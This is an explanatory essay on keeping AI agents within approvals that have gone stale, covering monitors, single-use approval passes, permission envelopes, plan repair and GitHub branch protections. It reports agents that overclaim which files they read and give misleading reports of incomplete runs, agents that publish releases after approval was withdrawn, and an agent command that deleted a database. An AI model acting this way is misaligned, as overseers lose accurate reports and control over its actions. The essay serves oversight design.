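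The planner could list its inputs, but Khan found that agents running on gpt-4o-mini often listed records they had not used. A human annotator judged 49% of the entries wrong, and a model judged 32% wrong. Such entries would mostly cause false alarms. It would be more worrying if the agent never read a record it was supposed to read. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), agents left at least one required file completely unread in 67.9% of runs, and most of their reports on incomplete runs were misleading. An approver who trusted such a report might believe the plan took account of a file the planner had never opened.

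It is therefore better for the surrounding system to log what the planner reads, although such logs have limits. Zhao (2026), in *GRADE*, distinguishes dependencies that appear in an agent's ordinary log, those that extra logging declares, and those that an analyst infers from an assumption. Even the first kind shows only that two steps touched the same resource, not that the later step relied on what it found there. Zhao also tested whether logged dependencies help predict which runs fail. In six collections of agent runs, they did no better than fake dependencies that gave each step the same number of links but to different earlier steps. The test was narrow, because it used only four summary statistics, two of which could not differ between the real and fake links. Still, a log of what a planner read is best treated as a list of what it may have relied on.

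### Changed inputs that do no harm

An outdated input doesn't necessarily make a plan worse or lead to a bad result. If r₄ had only corrected the spelling of the customer's name, PlanFence would still have requested a new plan, because it compares the identities of records, not their meaning. The 10 executors mentioned earlier took the right action from a stale plan. In 600 runs, Khan's agents each wrote to their own record and read from shared reference records. A model judged their combined work coherent every time, whether they had read current or outdated versions.

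Current inputs don't guarantee a good plan either. When Chen and colleagues replayed the 30 recorded decisions with no change to the requirement, two of them were wrong. A failed check on derivation is therefore a reason to review the plan, but it doesn't show what the result will be. In these experiments, a review took one more model call of about 0.6 seconds. A human approver's time costs far more than a model call, so before interrupting anyone, a company would want to know whether the change threatens an approved property or favours a rejected option.

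### What an approver would have to write down

Even a perfect record of the planner's reasons would not include the approver's. The planner may have chosen a four-step migration because it was quick, while the approver accepted it because it was cheap. The approver has to record their own reasons separately before anyone can monitor them.

For each alternative, Fritz and McIlraith's annotated plans store the steps, whether those steps could run, the expected cost, and the facts these depend on. They include alternatives that were impossible at the time, because a later change may make them possible. The approver's record for the migration, modeled on these plans, might look like this.

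| What the approver relied on | What to record on Monday | What would show that the reason has gone |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The inventory of the old store was accurate | The exact version that the approver read | A newer version, or a mismatch with the store itself |
| No record would be lost | The property, worded to cover every record in either store and not just Monday's 10,000 | A record in the old store that the new one lacks after copying |
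| No other team used the old store | The assumption, and the access log that can confirm it | A read or write by another team |
| The transfer service was unavailable | The rejected option and the reason for rejecting it | The supplier opens the service in the region |
| The plan was the cheapest that would work | The cost of each option and the prices behind it | Another option's cost falls below the plan's |

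The record should cover what the approver relied on, including material they didn't read. If they read only a one-page summary, the record must link that summary to the inventory it was based on. Old versions must also remain available so that people can tell what has changed. *PACMI* (2026), a design for agent memory, keeps outdated records for later use and, when one is invalid, passes that information along its links to the records that depend on it.

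Approvers may find it hard to list their reasons from scratch. Sun and He's definition suggests an easier question: which of these facts would have changed your answer if it had been different? This works only for facts that someone thinks to mention. Each fact on the list also needs a source for its current state. Someone would have to take responsibility for the assumption that no law requires the company to keep the old store, since it has no obvious owner as the inventory does.

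Some reasons for a plan are not worth monitoring. Boutilier weighs the cost of monitoring against the value of the information, which depends on how likely it is to change the plan and how good the best alternative is. Suppose each check costs $5 of staff time. If there is a 2% chance that the transfer service will open by Wednesday, and switching to it would save $100, checking whether it has opened is worth only $2. If there is also a 2% chance that another team has started using the old store, and deleting it would then cost the company $20,000, checking the access log is worth up to $400.

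## Whether the permission still holds

A record of the approver's reasons helps to show whether a plan is still good, but not whether the executor still has permission to carry it out. Suppose no late batch arrives in the migration, but the approver withdraws permission on Tuesday because the company may sell the application. The four steps would still move the application and keep every record, but the executor may no longer perform them. In the original example, nobody withdraws the permission given on Monday, but carrying out the plan on Wednesday destroys 200 records.

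Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, tested AI programming agents whose plan was still good after their permission had been withdrawn. The agents had to fix old bugs in a software library and publish the result, but the release service silently withdrew its approval after they had read it. In 12 runs with agents on GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, the service checked only the state of the code repository. All 12 releases went live, and the code passed its tests every time. In 12 further runs the service also checked the approval, and no unapproved release reached production.

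In *Approved Too Late*, Shraga, Eshel and Gorelik (2026) studied the opposite case, where a permission still stands but the action is no longer acceptable. They simulated five systems that adjust their own settings as conditions change, such as a sensor network that has to keep its data losses under 10%. Each action was checked against an exact rule before approval, so every approval was correct when given. Eight simulation steps later, between 3.4% and 24.7% of the approved actions, depending on the system, no longer satisfied the rule, although nobody had revoked their approval.

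A service that checks both questions must also make sure both answers come from the same approval. In an example from Santos-Grueiro, an approver permits a change to a support ticket at version 7. After the ticket moves to version 8, the approver permits the change again, then revokes this second approval. A service that doesn't match the answers to a single approval could find that the first is still live and the second fits the current version, and go ahead even though no live approval covers the change at version 8.

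### Two correct approvals and one broken limit

*Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems* (Peng and Wu, 2026) describes a team that may spend 10 credits a day and has already spent 9. Two agents each ask to transfer 1 credit, from different accounts. The system checks both requests before either transfer goes through, so it approves each one because only 9 credits have been spent. Both transfers then go ahead, and spending reaches 11. The conflict is in the team's budget, which both decisions relied on, so a search for conflicting changes to the accounts would miss it.

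Human review leaves much more time for this to happen. Suppose the system sends the first transfer to a reviewer when the team has spent 9 credits. While the reviewer is deciding, the second transfer goes through and brings spending to 10. If the reviewer then approves the first transfer and the system makes it without rechecking the budget, spending reaches 11. Peng and Wu use "stale approval" only for this delayed version and call the general problem "stale authorization". Here, "stale approval" covers both, because in both the system acts on a permission after the facts behind it have changed.

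Their condition for avoiding the problem is *policy-state serializability*. The policy state is the set of facts that the rules depend on, such as how much the team has spent. Overlapping actions meet the condition if someone could put them in a single order in which every decision was correct when its turn came. In slightly simplified symbols,

dᵢ = P(rᵢ, Sᵢ)

where rᵢ is the request for action i, Sᵢ is the policy state just before that action, P is the policy, and dᵢ is the decision to allow or deny. An allowed action changes the state and a denied one leaves it alone. The order must produce the same effects and the same final state as the real events, and an action that finished before another began must come first.

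The two transfers fail this test in either order. Whichever came second would start with 10 credits already spent, so the policy would deny it, but both transfers went through. Teams with separate budgets can make transfers simultaneously and still pass the test, so the system doesn't have to handle one action at a time.

The condition covers only written rules. If the migration's only rule were that step 4 needs a live approval, deleting the old store on Wednesday would satisfy it. The policy would also have to require that the new store hold every record in the old one, the condition found by regression. Peng and Wu's guarantee also assumes that every change to the policy state goes through their system, so it does not cover a script that edits the budget directly.

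### Reserving the facts or checking them again

A system can keep the team within its limit in two main ways while a reviewer decides. It can *reserve* the credit when the first request goes to the reviewer, so the second request fails and the first can still go ahead if the reviewer approves it. Or it can leave the credit available and *recheck* the budget when the reviewer answers, so the second request goes through and the first fails even though the reviewer approved it. In the migration, making the old store read-only is a kind of reservation, and comparing the two stores again just before the deletion is a recheck.

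Peng and Wu built both methods into a prototype called MasuGate. In one test, 256 transfers competed for a budget with room for 50. Two systems that checked the policy only when each request arrived let through about 80 on average, while MasuGate let through exactly 50 with either method. A single lock on the whole system and a set of rules written directly into the database code also let through exactly 50, so the important thing is to join the check to the action, which can be done in several ways.

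In a second test, 10% of transfers waited one second for approval while other transfers competed for the same budgets. The last two columns show how many unrelated transfers finished during that wait.

| Method | Pending approvals that became stale | Unrelated transfers finished, 16 teams | Unrelated transfers finished, 64 teams |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lock the whole system | 0% | 0% | 0% |
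| Recheck after the reviewer answers | 100% | 75.0% | 18.0% |
| Make rivals for the same budget wait | 0% | 39.1% | 7.5% |
| Reserve the budget | 0% | 56.2% | 12.4% |

Rechecking never let a stale approval through, but it wasted every reviewer's decision because rivals in this test always got to the budget first. More approvals would survive on a budget with less competition. Reservation kept every approval, though it slowed unrelated work more than rechecking did.

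Peng and Wu also simulated a purchasing department, using scripts in place of language models. MasuGate completed 70.6 orders on average with either method, all of them valid. Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit completed 71.6, of which 12.6 relied on stale decisions. Omnigent, another governance tool, completed 107.6, of which 41.4 relied on stale decisions. Microsoft's tool enforced its own daily cost limit correctly but made errors with team budgets and stock, which it checked before the delay but did not protect afterwards.

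Reservation works best for things that can run out, such as money or stock. A company cannot reserve a supplier's good reputation or next month's law, so it has to recheck those. *Right to History* (2026) describes a system that combines reserving and rechecking. The system reserves an action's cost while a person decides. If the person agrees, the system checks the action again, because the agent's permissions may have changed during the wait. If the person refuses, the agent still loses a fifth of the reserved amount. No answer by the deadline counts as a refusal.

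The *Agent-First Tool API* (2026) saves a snapshot of the tool call when it asks for approval and resumes from that snapshot afterwards, so none of the call's parameters can change during the wait. The action therefore matches the approved plan exactly, and an agent can't substitute a different target. But the snapshot doesn't show whether the situation has changed since it was saved.

### When to recheck, and what to compare

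Santos-Grueiro collected 17 published security advisories about AI agent products whose approvals did not cover what the agent went on to do. In five of them, something had changed since the approval. For example, OpenClaw could run a script that someone had rewritten after it was approved, and could carry out a queued action after the policy had become stricter. In the other 12, the approval had never covered the action. Santos-Grueiro also found that two agent frameworks, LangChain and OpenHands, ran approved calls without rereading the approval or the outside state.

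A recheck has to happen together with the action. Otherwise a fact can change between the two, as it did in one trial of PlanFence. Santos-Grueiro tested this with two services, one that held tickets and one that held approvals. One program read both services before changing a ticket. It stopped if the approval was already gone, but went ahead if the approver withdrew it just after the check. The method that worked used a single-use pass, which the approval service issued for one exact change and the ticket service used up in the same operation that made the change.

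This pass is also called a reservation, but it reserves the permission, not the budget. Its weakness is that it stays valid until it expires, even if the approver changes their mind. If a pass lasts ten seconds and the approver withdraws permission after one, the agent can still act for about nine more seconds.

He and Yu (2026), in *Sovereign Execution Broker*, describe what a recheck might compare. Their broker is a service that holds the credentials for changing a company's cloud systems, so that agents cannot make changes without it. Before an approved action, it tests whether

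Distance(Project(E), Project(S)) ≤ ε

where E is the recorded situation at approval, S is the present situation, Project keeps only the facts relevant to the action, and ε is the tolerance for that action. This is very close to a formula for situational closeness. Because E comes from the time of approval, the test can also catch slow drift. The formula does not settle which facts Project should keep, but regression can help to find them.

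The broker also confirms that the policy has not changed, that nobody has revoked the approval, and that the agent has not already used it. If the broker cannot complete these checks for a high-risk action, it refuses the request. In He and Yu's example, an agent has approval to open a network port, but someone shuts down that part of the network before the agent does so. The broker rejects the request even though it still matches the approval word for word.

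### An approval for one payment

*Beyond Approved Actions* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a company that approves changing invoice 4711 from "pending" to "paid", then puts the vendor on a blocklist before the agent has made the change. The invoice, the command and the agent's access to the database are all unchanged, but the company gave its approval when the vendor was still acceptable.

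Their system, EffectMatch, deals with this in two steps. It first ties the approval to one version of the task's state, one version of the plan, the approver, an expiry time and a single transaction. If any of these doesn't match when the agent tries to act, the approval is invalid. Checking the plan's version keeps the agent close to the approved plan, while checking the state's version keeps it close to the situation in which the plan was approved. Blocklisting the vendor changes the task's state, so the old approval no longer permits the payment.

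EffectMatch then claims the approval just before the first step that has an effect. Each approval covers one attempt, so neither another process nor a retry by the agent can use it again. The approval stays used even if the system crashes immediately after the claim. The company may then have to approve the payment again, but a restarted system can't pay twice on one approval.

Zhang and colleagues tested EffectMatch with and without some of its parts. In 45 runs, the agent's result was correct but its approval belonged to a different transaction. The full system rejected all 45, while a version without the link between approval and transaction accepted them all. In another 20 runs, an agent reused a spent approval. The full system refused each time, while a version without the single-use rule produced a duplicate effect each time. The researchers created these faults deliberately, so the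 results show which faults the checks catch but not how often they occur.

EffectMatch also compares the changes an action makes with the changes the company approved, and can often cancel the action if they differ. This is useful if, for example, the database sends a notification that nobody approved. It would not help with the blocklisted vendor, because marking the invoice as paid is exactly the change the company approved.

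Like PlanFence's check, this one can miss facts that nobody included in the task's state, such as a blocklist kept by another department, and it can react to changes that do not matter.

### Which changes a permission should survive

Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?*, propose deciding in advance which changes leave a permission valid. They call the problem *authorization continuity* and focus on changes to the executor. After a person approves an agent, it may store new memories, acquire new tools or pass work to another agent. Someone who trusted Monday's executor to delete a database may have no opinion about Wednesday's.

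In their proposal, every grant of permission has two limits. The *transition envelope* is a list of the kinds of change that the grant may survive. The *effect ceiling* is the full set of effects that the agent could ever be allowed to cause under the grant. Below the ceiling, the agent's permissions can shrink at any time and can grow if there is suitable evidence, such as a good test record. In symbols,

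Pₜ = P′ₜ ∩ B

where P′ₜ is the set of permissions proposed for the agent at time t, B is the ceiling, and Pₜ is what the agent gets. Evidence cannot raise the ceiling, because the agent may have produced the evidence itself. Only a new grant from the user can do that.

The two limits work separately. Suppose the migration's envelope includes updates to the executor's notes but not a change of model. If the executor asks for access to the payroll, the ceiling blocks the request and the grant continues. If the company switches the executor to a different model, the monitor suspends the grant, even if the new model would perform the same four steps. The grant can also be suspended when the agent stays the same. Moving from testing code to publishing it counts as a change because publishing has more serious consequences.

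Zhang and Zhang prove that no change can take the agent's effects beyond the ceiling if every effect passes through a monitor that the agent cannot alter and that never underestimates an action's effects. Deleting the old store was within the ceiling on both Monday and Wednesday, so only the envelope could have stopped the deletion and saved the late records.

They compare their proposal with five other rules. The table simplifies their comparison and adds the main difficulties with their own rule.

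| Rule | What ends or limits the permission | Main drawback |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Approval for a whole session | No change ends it | A changed agent inherits everything that the original could do |
| Confirmation of every action | Each action needs a new decision | It interrupts the user most often |
| Voiding on any change of state | Any change, however small | It catches everything but rejects many harmless changes |
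| Voiding when the tools change | A change to the list of tools | It misses changes in memory, delegation, the stage of the task and safeguards |
| Earned autonomy | A limit that good performance can raise | There may be no final limit |
| Envelope and ceiling | A change outside the envelope; effects never exceed the ceiling | Someone has to choose both limits well |

The safety of confirming every action depends on what the approver knows. An approver who confirms step 4 on Wednesday without hearing that a batch is late is only repeating the judgement they made on Monday.

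Zhang and Zhang acknowledge that their paper is a formal proposal without measurements. They suggest that future experiments measure how often old grants persist, how often harmless changes suspend a grant, and how often users have to approve again. They also leave open a problem they call compositional drift, in which several changes are each permitted but dangerous together. For example, adding a software package and editing a setting might each be permitted but together open a route to the internet.

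*Runtime Control for AI Agents* (Bhadane, Yerramsetti and colleagues, 2026) reports a small test comparing a system that voids an approval after any change with one that monitors only the relevant facts. The researchers wrote five cases in which 10 to 20 irrelevant events followed an approval. Voiding after any change led to 74 repeat decisions and cancelled five approvals unnecessarily, while the other system did neither. In a larger set of 42 cases, both systems caught all 15 stale approvals. The researchers specified the relevant facts themselves, so the test does not show how well a system could find them.

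### If nobody said what should happen

Most approvers don't list the changes under which their approval would still hold. The person who approved the migration on Monday didn't say what to do if the facts changed. The executor could assume that the permission lasts until someone withdraws it, or that it lapses when something important changes.

One argument for continuing is that an approver who wanted a condition could have stated it. Something is always changing, so if permissions lapsed easily, nobody could rely on them. Most changes may be harmless, as they were in Fritz and McIlraith's market experiment. Asking again also takes people's time. In Bhadane and colleagues' larger test, a system that checked each approval only once sent 5 of 43 proposed actions to a person, while one that voided approvals after relevant changes sent 14. An approver who receives many unnecessary questions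 may stop reading them carefully.

The argument for letting an approval lapse is that very little can be inferred from an approver's silence about changes they never thought of. Monday's approver, for example, never considered the late batch. The executor is also more likely than the approver to know about a change, so it is better placed to raise it. And a mistaken pause usually does less harm than a mistaken deletion. In the same test by Bhadane and colleagues, 23 actions should not have gone ahead given the final facts. The system that checked once let 15 of them take effect, while the system that voided approvals let 1 take effect.

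Bhadane and colleagues distinguish between an *approval*, which records that someone made a decision, and an *allowance*, which permits the executor to proceed now. In their example, an insurance agent may approve claims under $5,000 without a senior colleague. It approves one for $4,800, but before it pays, a new estimate puts the loss at $7,200. The approval stays on record as a valid decision, but the allowance ends and the claim goes to a senior colleague. An unrelated event would leave both in place. The distinction makes it easier to accept that a permission has lapsed, since the lapse doesn't imply that the approver made a mistake.

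Under their rule, an allowance that has ended does not come back, even if the estimate returns to $4,800. This can cause unnecessary work, but an estimate that rises by half and then falls again may well be in dispute, and the approver would probably want to know. The rule was clearly too strict in one of their cases, where the amount changed but stayed within the same limit. The system still required a new decision, which turned out the same as the first.

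By default, it seems better for a permission to lapse when a change affects an approved property and to continue when the change clearly does not. The hardest cases are changes whose relevance nobody has worked out. For these, Bhadane and colleagues recommend watching more facts or asking for a review, and accept that this means more interruptions. An approver can avoid much of this uncertainty by specifying at the start which changes end the permission, as some laws and code-review tools already do.

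## What small repairs restore, and the case for keeping to the plan

When the world changes, the executor can often add, drop or swap a few steps and carry on without a new plan. Planning researchers call this *plan repair*. A small repair usually restores only the executor's ability to continue, and the plan may lose other properties it had when it was approved. Small repairs still appeal to approvers, because a plan that has barely changed seems to need little fresh scrutiny.

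### A full store

Suppose the executor has not yet started the data migration. On Tuesday another team moves its audit logs into the new store and fills it. Step 1 needs room there, so the executor cannot copy anything. Three repairs would make room. The table shows each one inserted before the original four steps, which still cost $450.

| Repair | Added actions | Distance from the approved plan | Records lost | Total cost |
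| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Delete the audit logs | 1 | 1/9 ≈ 0.11 | All the logs | $455 |
| Buy more room | 1 | 1/9 ≈ 0.11 | None | $510 |
| Archive the logs, verify the archive, delete the logs | 3 | 3/11 ≈ 0.27 | None | $480 |

All three let the migration finish. But the approver was relying on no record being lost from either store and on the cost staying under $500, and each one-action repair violates at least one of these conditions. Archiving meets them all, assuming the approver would count an archived log as kept, but it departs furthest from the approved plan.

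*Optimally stable plan repair* (Saetti and Scala, 2025) describes a method that finds the repair closest to the original plan, measuring distance by the number of missing and extra actions. If the goal specifies only where the application runs, the method selects either one-action repair over archiving, which adds three actions. If the goal also includes the records and the spending limit, neither one-action repair solves the problem, and archiving becomes the closest repair that does. Minimising the distance is therefore harmless in itself, but it doesn't protect a property that nobody wrote into the problem.

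Many repair programs respond only to steps that can no longer run. SHOPFIXER, which Goldman and colleagues built, works on hierarchical plans, in which a planner breaks a large task into smaller ones until it reaches actions an executor can perform. While planning, it records which action supplies each fact and which later task needs it. After an unexpected change, it finds the first task whose preconditions the change has broken and replans from the point where it chose that task. If every task still has its preconditions, SHOPFIXER treats the plan as sound, as it would have after Wednesday's late batch.

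Minimising changes to the world instead of changes to the plan, as Pozanco and colleagues do, may not lead to a better repair. They assume that any change the goal does not mention is undesirable. In the full-store example, counting changes this way would rank buying more room first, because it leaves the logs where they are, and deletion ahead of archiving. Deleting a log changes one fact, since the log is no longer in the new store, while archiving it changes two, since it is also now in the archive.

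### Whether repair is easier than planning afresh

Nebel and Koehler (1995), in *Plan Reuse versus Plan Generation*, proved that reusing an old plan is, in the worst case, as hard as making a new one, even when the old and new problems are very similar.

A simple construction shows how this can happen. Any planning problem, however hard, can be given a shortcut, which is a single action that reaches the goal as long as a certain service is open. The plan is then one step long. If the service closes, only one fact has changed, but the old plan is no help and the planner faces the original problem. For example, if a company planned to migrate using its cloud supplier's transfer service and the supplier withdrew it, someone would have to work out the whole migration.

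Nebel and Koehler also found that "conservative" repair, which keeps as much of the old plan as possible, can be strictly harder than planning from scratch. The planner must find a plan that works and also make sure that no other working plan keeps more of the old one.

These results imply that even a small change in the situation can require a large repair, or a lot of effort to find one. Because they concern the hardest cases, they do not show that repair is usually slow. They measure the planner's effort, not the approver's, and do not show whether a repaired plan keeps its approved properties.

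In practice, repair often saves effort. Fox and colleagues found that adapting an existing plan kept the result closer to the original than replanning did, and could also be more efficient. They altered the starting state or the goals to simulate changes between the end of planning and the start of execution. Goldman and colleagues extended the comparison to changes partway through execution, using more than 700 problems from three standard sets. In these problems, a shipment might fail, a planetary rover might lose a sample, or a satellite might lose power.

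Goldman and colleagues tested SHOPFIXER and an extended version of Fox and colleagues' program. Both stayed closer to the original plan when they repaired it than when they replanned. SHOPFIXER also repaired plans substantially faster than it replanned. With the other program, repair was clearly faster only on the shipping problems. On the first 17 of the 20 rover problems, that program took about 0.02 seconds either way, too little time for any difference to show. The researchers had designed the disturbances so that every problem could still be solved, but a real change may make a problem unsolvable.

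Saetti and Scala varied how much the starting state changed by applying one, two or five random actions to it. They gave the planner up to 30 minutes per problem. The table shows how many of 106 problems it solved for each number of random actions, using a basic search method.

| Random actions applied to the starting state | Solved by finding the closest repair | Solved by replanning |
| --- | --- | --- |
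| 1 | 75 | 60 |
| 2 | 65 | 62 |
| 5 | 53 | 59 |

Repair did best when the situation was still close to the original one. Saetti and Scala suspect that after a larger change, a repair method wastes effort on old actions that are no longer relevant. But a stronger planner solved more of the 318 problems by replanning (243) than by repair (222). For planners that accept any workable plan instead of searching for the best one, the size of the change made little difference.

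Requiring a new plan to stay close to the old one can also slow planning. In the warehouse tests by Talamadupula and colleagues, replanning without constraints was orders of magnitude faster than searching for a plan similar to the old one. However, their method did not reuse any of the original search, as plan repair usually does to save time.

### The case for staying close

An approver probably cares less about speed than about the work of checking a plan. Saetti and Scala consider stability important when people have already put considerable effort into validating a plan. In one of their test domains, the closest repairs differed from the original plan by 3 actions on average, while new plans differed by 35. Someone who has spent a day studying a plan can review three changes quickly, but 35 may take another day. Goldman and colleagues add that radical changes after trivial upsets confuse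 users.

In *A Theory of Intra-Agent Replanning*, Talamadupula, Smith and colleagues call the effort of comparing a new plan with the old one *reverification complexity*. In their example, a rock blocks a planetary rover's path. The rover may have to react at once, so it does better to compute a new route than to salvage the old one. But when people oversee the plan, changes have to satisfy mission controllers on Earth and pass mechanical and electrical checks on the rover. Staying close to the old plan reduces the work of satisfying the controllers and passing the checks.

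Another reason to stay close to the plan is that the planner's model may be incomplete. Talamadupula and colleagues note that a plan made with such a model may need extra simulation or computation to make up for what the model lacks. Suppose the company had rehearsed the four migration steps on a test copy and fixed several problems that the model does not describe. A new step would not have the benefit of that rehearsal. This may be the best argument for plan closeness, because it applies even when the model shows no flaw in a repair.

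Staying close to the original plan can take extra steps, though. In Saetti and Scala's example, an agent crossing a grid to collect a key finds a wall in its way. A fresh route takes six moves, while the route closest to the original takes eight because the agent has to go back and around the wall to rejoin its old path. The two extra moves may be worth it to keep a plan that somebody has already checked.

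### Promises to others

Other agents may have built their own plans around the approved one. For example, one rover might count on another to send its results back to Earth. *Plan Commitment* (Babli, Sapena and Onaindia, 2023) shows that a plan's actions may be the wrong thing to preserve, although this dependence seems like a further reason to keep them the same.

In one example, a delivery agent plans to drive a van to a city and tells a second agent that the van will be there by a certain time. The second agent plans to use the van for a delivery to a village that trucks cannot reach. Then the first agent's driver becomes unavailable, and the van turns out to be in a nearby village. One repair replaces the five original actions with five that use a truck, a distance of 10 actions from the original plan. The other sends a new driver to fetch the van, which takes nine new actions and gives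 a distance of 14. The truck plan is closer to the original, but under it the second agent finds no van in the city and loses 368 units of time.

Babli and colleagues propose measuring how close two plans are by comparing the objects they use, such as vehicles and drivers. Keeping the same van counts as closest, followed by using another van, then using a truck. The plan that fetches the van scores 0.40 and the truck plan scores 0.57, where lower means closer.

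They then ran 20 trials in each of three domains. The table shows the share of trials in which the second agent's plan did not fail and, in brackets, the average time that agent lost.

| Domain | Replanning | Repair that keeps the actions close | Repair that keeps the objects close |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Deliveries | 15% (415.6) | 20% (745.8) | 65% (94.5) |
| Rovers sharing tools | 40% (14.05) | 40% (15.55) | 40% (1.55) |
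| Robots sharing locked doors | 35% (333.25) | 35% (333.25) | 100% (0) |

Keeping the objects close greatly reduced the harm to the second agent. In the rover trials it prevented no failures, but the second agent recovered from them faster. However, the first agent lost more time in the delivery trials, an average of 134.4 units compared with 53.5 when it kept its actions close. The researchers had tailored the domains so that the agents could interfere with each other, and each method used a different planner, so some of the difference may come from the planners.

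Repairs that kept the actions close to the original plan did little or nothing to protect the second agent, which fits the results of the warehouse tests. To keep promises, an executor has to know what others are relying on, which depends on the other actors in the situation and may not be written in the plan. In the migration, the finance team may not care how many steps the executor adds, as long as the team can still produce its monthly report.

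### Who may judge a departure

Another advantage of plan closeness, which none of these experiments measured, is that an outsider can check it. Anyone with the approved plan and a reliable log of the executor's actions can list the differences without accessing the databases or trusting the executor's explanation. A year later, an auditor could still establish that the executor had added "delete the audit logs", but might find it much harder to establish how full the store had been or whether anybody still needed the logs.

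A company might therefore set a limit on plan distance, such as letting the executor make any change that scores 0.15 or less without asking. The executor could then delete the logs freely but would need permission to archive them first. If the limit were 0.10, it would need permission for both, and also for a harmless extra check of the copy, which scores 1/9, the same as deletion. No limit on plan distance would allow archiving without also allowing deletion.

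The opposite policy would let the executor depart from the plan as far as necessary to preserve what the approver relied on. There are good reasons for this. The approver presumably cared more about the records and the budget than about the number of steps, and an executor that finds a full store may understand the problem better than an approver who last looked on Monday.

But the executor would be judging its own departures from the plan. A system whose task is to finish the migration can find reasons for almost any change that lets it finish. It might conclude that the logs are too old to matter, or that another team must have a copy. These reasons need not be dishonest. Grigorev's programming agent had a plausible reason for the command that deleted the database. An executor may also sincerely try to preserve the approved properties but miss one that the approver never mentioned.

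A separate check answers part of this objection. The executor can propose any repair, and a monitor that it cannot alter then tests the repaired plan against the conditions that regression gives for each approved property. Deleting the logs fails the test for records, buying more space fails the test for cost, and archiving passes both. The executor's reasons for a repair do not affect the result. An executor checked this way can safely have more freedom than one that checks its own repairs.

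Like regression, the check can miss a property that nobody recorded or an error in the description of the new steps. Keeping to familiar steps offers some protection against both, but only while the situation is also familiar.

The company could also set its limit by the kind of step, letting the executor add any number of read-only checks but requiring permission for any new deletion, whatever the distance. An outsider could still use the log to check that the executor followed this rule, as long as the tools did what their descriptions said.

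### Stopping halfway

An executor in doubt can also stop. This is usually safe before the first step, but once the plan is under way, stopping departs from it and has its own effects. An executor that stops after the third of the four migration steps ends up at a distance of 1/7, or about 0.14, from the approved plan. One that stops after the copy ends up at 3/5, or 0.6.

These distances do not predict the harm well. Stopping after step 3 would have been the right choice on Wednesday, because the late records would have survived in the old store, though the company would have paid for two stores a little longer. But if the company had made the old store read-only before the copy to prevent late records, stopping after the copy would have left the application unable to save anything until someone lifted the restriction. With the repair that deletes the logs first, stopping just before the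 copy would be even worse, since the logs would be gone and the migration would not have started.

A safe stop may therefore need steps that aren't in the approved plan, such as making the old store writable again. If the approver has not agreed to these in advance, the executor has to choose between leaving the application stuck and making another change on its own authority. An approver can avoid this by asking, for each step, what state the company would be in if the executor stopped there.

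Repair programs also have to work around what has already happened. Goldman and colleagues considered it unrealistic in many domains to assume, as some earlier methods did, that an agent could restore the facts to their initial state when a plan failed. SHOPFIXER "freezes" the part of the plan already carried out, together with the disturbance and its effects, so it can reconsider earlier planning decisions but cannot undo an action.

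Researchers disagree about how the completed steps should relate to the new plan. Goldman and colleagues compare SHOPFIXER with a system by Höller and colleagues that, unlike SHOPFIXER, requires every completed action to belong to the repaired hierarchy of tasks. Suppose the executor has copied half the records and can no longer copy the rest, but the supplier's transfer service is now available. SHOPFIXER could switch to the service and leave the half-finished copy behind. Höller and colleagues' system would allow this only if a recognised way of doing the whole task included both the partial copy and the transfer.

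Goldman and colleagues concede that the stricter rule is arguably more correct, but think it can limit repairs in counterintuitive ways. An approver might prefer it because it leaves no stray steps for someone to clean up. But it could also force the executor to stop when a good alternative was available. Under either rule, the half-finished copy still takes up space, and a check of the new plan has to start from the stores as they are now.

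### Two limits on the executor

Plan closeness is useful for limiting how much an executor may change on its own. The limit works best when it covers the kinds of changes as well as their number. It cannot be used to decide whether the executor should act, because an unchanged plan satisfies every limit on changes.

Situational closeness is useful for deciding when the executor may proceed, whether with the approved plan or with a repair. If the logs fill the new store, the limit on changes in the situation keeps the copy from starting. The limit on changes to the plan then determines whether the executor may archive the logs itself or has to ask. In either case, someone has to test the situation again before the copy begins.

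## Existing rules that reopen an unchanged plan

Programmers, engineers, public agencies and armed forces work under rules that can halt an approved plan even if nobody has edited it. The rules differ in what counts as a change in the situation, who has to notice it, and what happens to the work in the meantime.

### Code review on GitHub

GitHub is a website where programmers store and collaborate on code. The shared version of a program is usually kept on a main branch. To change it, a programmer edits a separate branch and opens a *pull request* so that others can review the edits and merge them into main. The *diff* is the list of lines added and removed. Here the diff is the plan, the reviewer is the approver, and merging carries the plan out. The main branch is part of the situation, and on a busy project it can change many times between approval and merge.

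GitHub's *About protected branches* describes two optional settings. The first dismisses stale approvals. GitHub saves the diff the reviewer approved, and if the diff later changes, GitHub cancels the approval and blocks the merge until someone approves again. This mainly protects plan closeness. The second setting requires a branch to be up to date with main before it can merge. The author has to bring in whatever others have merged in the meantime, and the project's automated tests then run on the combined code. This protects situational closeness.

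Suppose the main branch contains a function, wait(t), that pauses the program for t seconds. Two programmers start from the same version of main.

- Change A makes the function count in milliseconds, and turns every existing wait(30) into wait(30000).
- Change B adds a new file that copies records, calls wait(30) to give the database time to finish writing, and then checks the copy.

Reviewers approve both changes, and both pass their tests, which run against the old main branch. A merges first. B's diff hasn't changed since its reviewer approved it, and it touches no line that A touched, so there is no merge conflict. After B merges, the program waits 30 milliseconds instead of 30 seconds before checking the copy.

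| Settings in force | What happens to B after A merges |
| --- | --- |
| Neither | B merges and the pause is too short |
| Dismiss stale approvals | The same, because B's diff has not changed |
| Require an up-to-date branch | The tests run on A and B together, and GitHub blocks B if one of them catches the short pause |
| Both | The same tests run, and GitHub may also require a new approval |

An older announcement, GitHub's *Protected Branches Improvements*, gives this kind of failure as the reason for requiring up-to-date branches. It also made the requirement optional, because the extra test runs burdened teams that merge many changes.

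The two settings overlap a little, because a diff depends on the version it is compared with, so even the first setting depends partly on the surrounding code. The *merge base* is the latest version that a branch and main have in common, and bringing A into B's branch moves it forward. GitHub dismisses approvals if the new merge base brings in new changes. If it doesn't, approvals survive in most cases, according to GitHub's *Security enhancements to required approvals on pull requests* (2023).

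GitHub automatically checks whether main has changed, so nobody has to notice it. Blocking the merge also does little harm, because unmerged code doesn't affect the program's users. However, the second setting relies on tests to detect any problem the change causes, so B passes if no test measures the pause. A reviewer who has to approve again may also miss the problem, because the lines they see are the same as before and A's change is elsewhere.

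Teams that merge often can use a merge queue, which tests each request on top of the latest main branch and the requests ahead of it, so authors don't have to keep updating their branches. Administrators can bypass all of these protections unless the team turns on a separate setting that applies them to administrators too.

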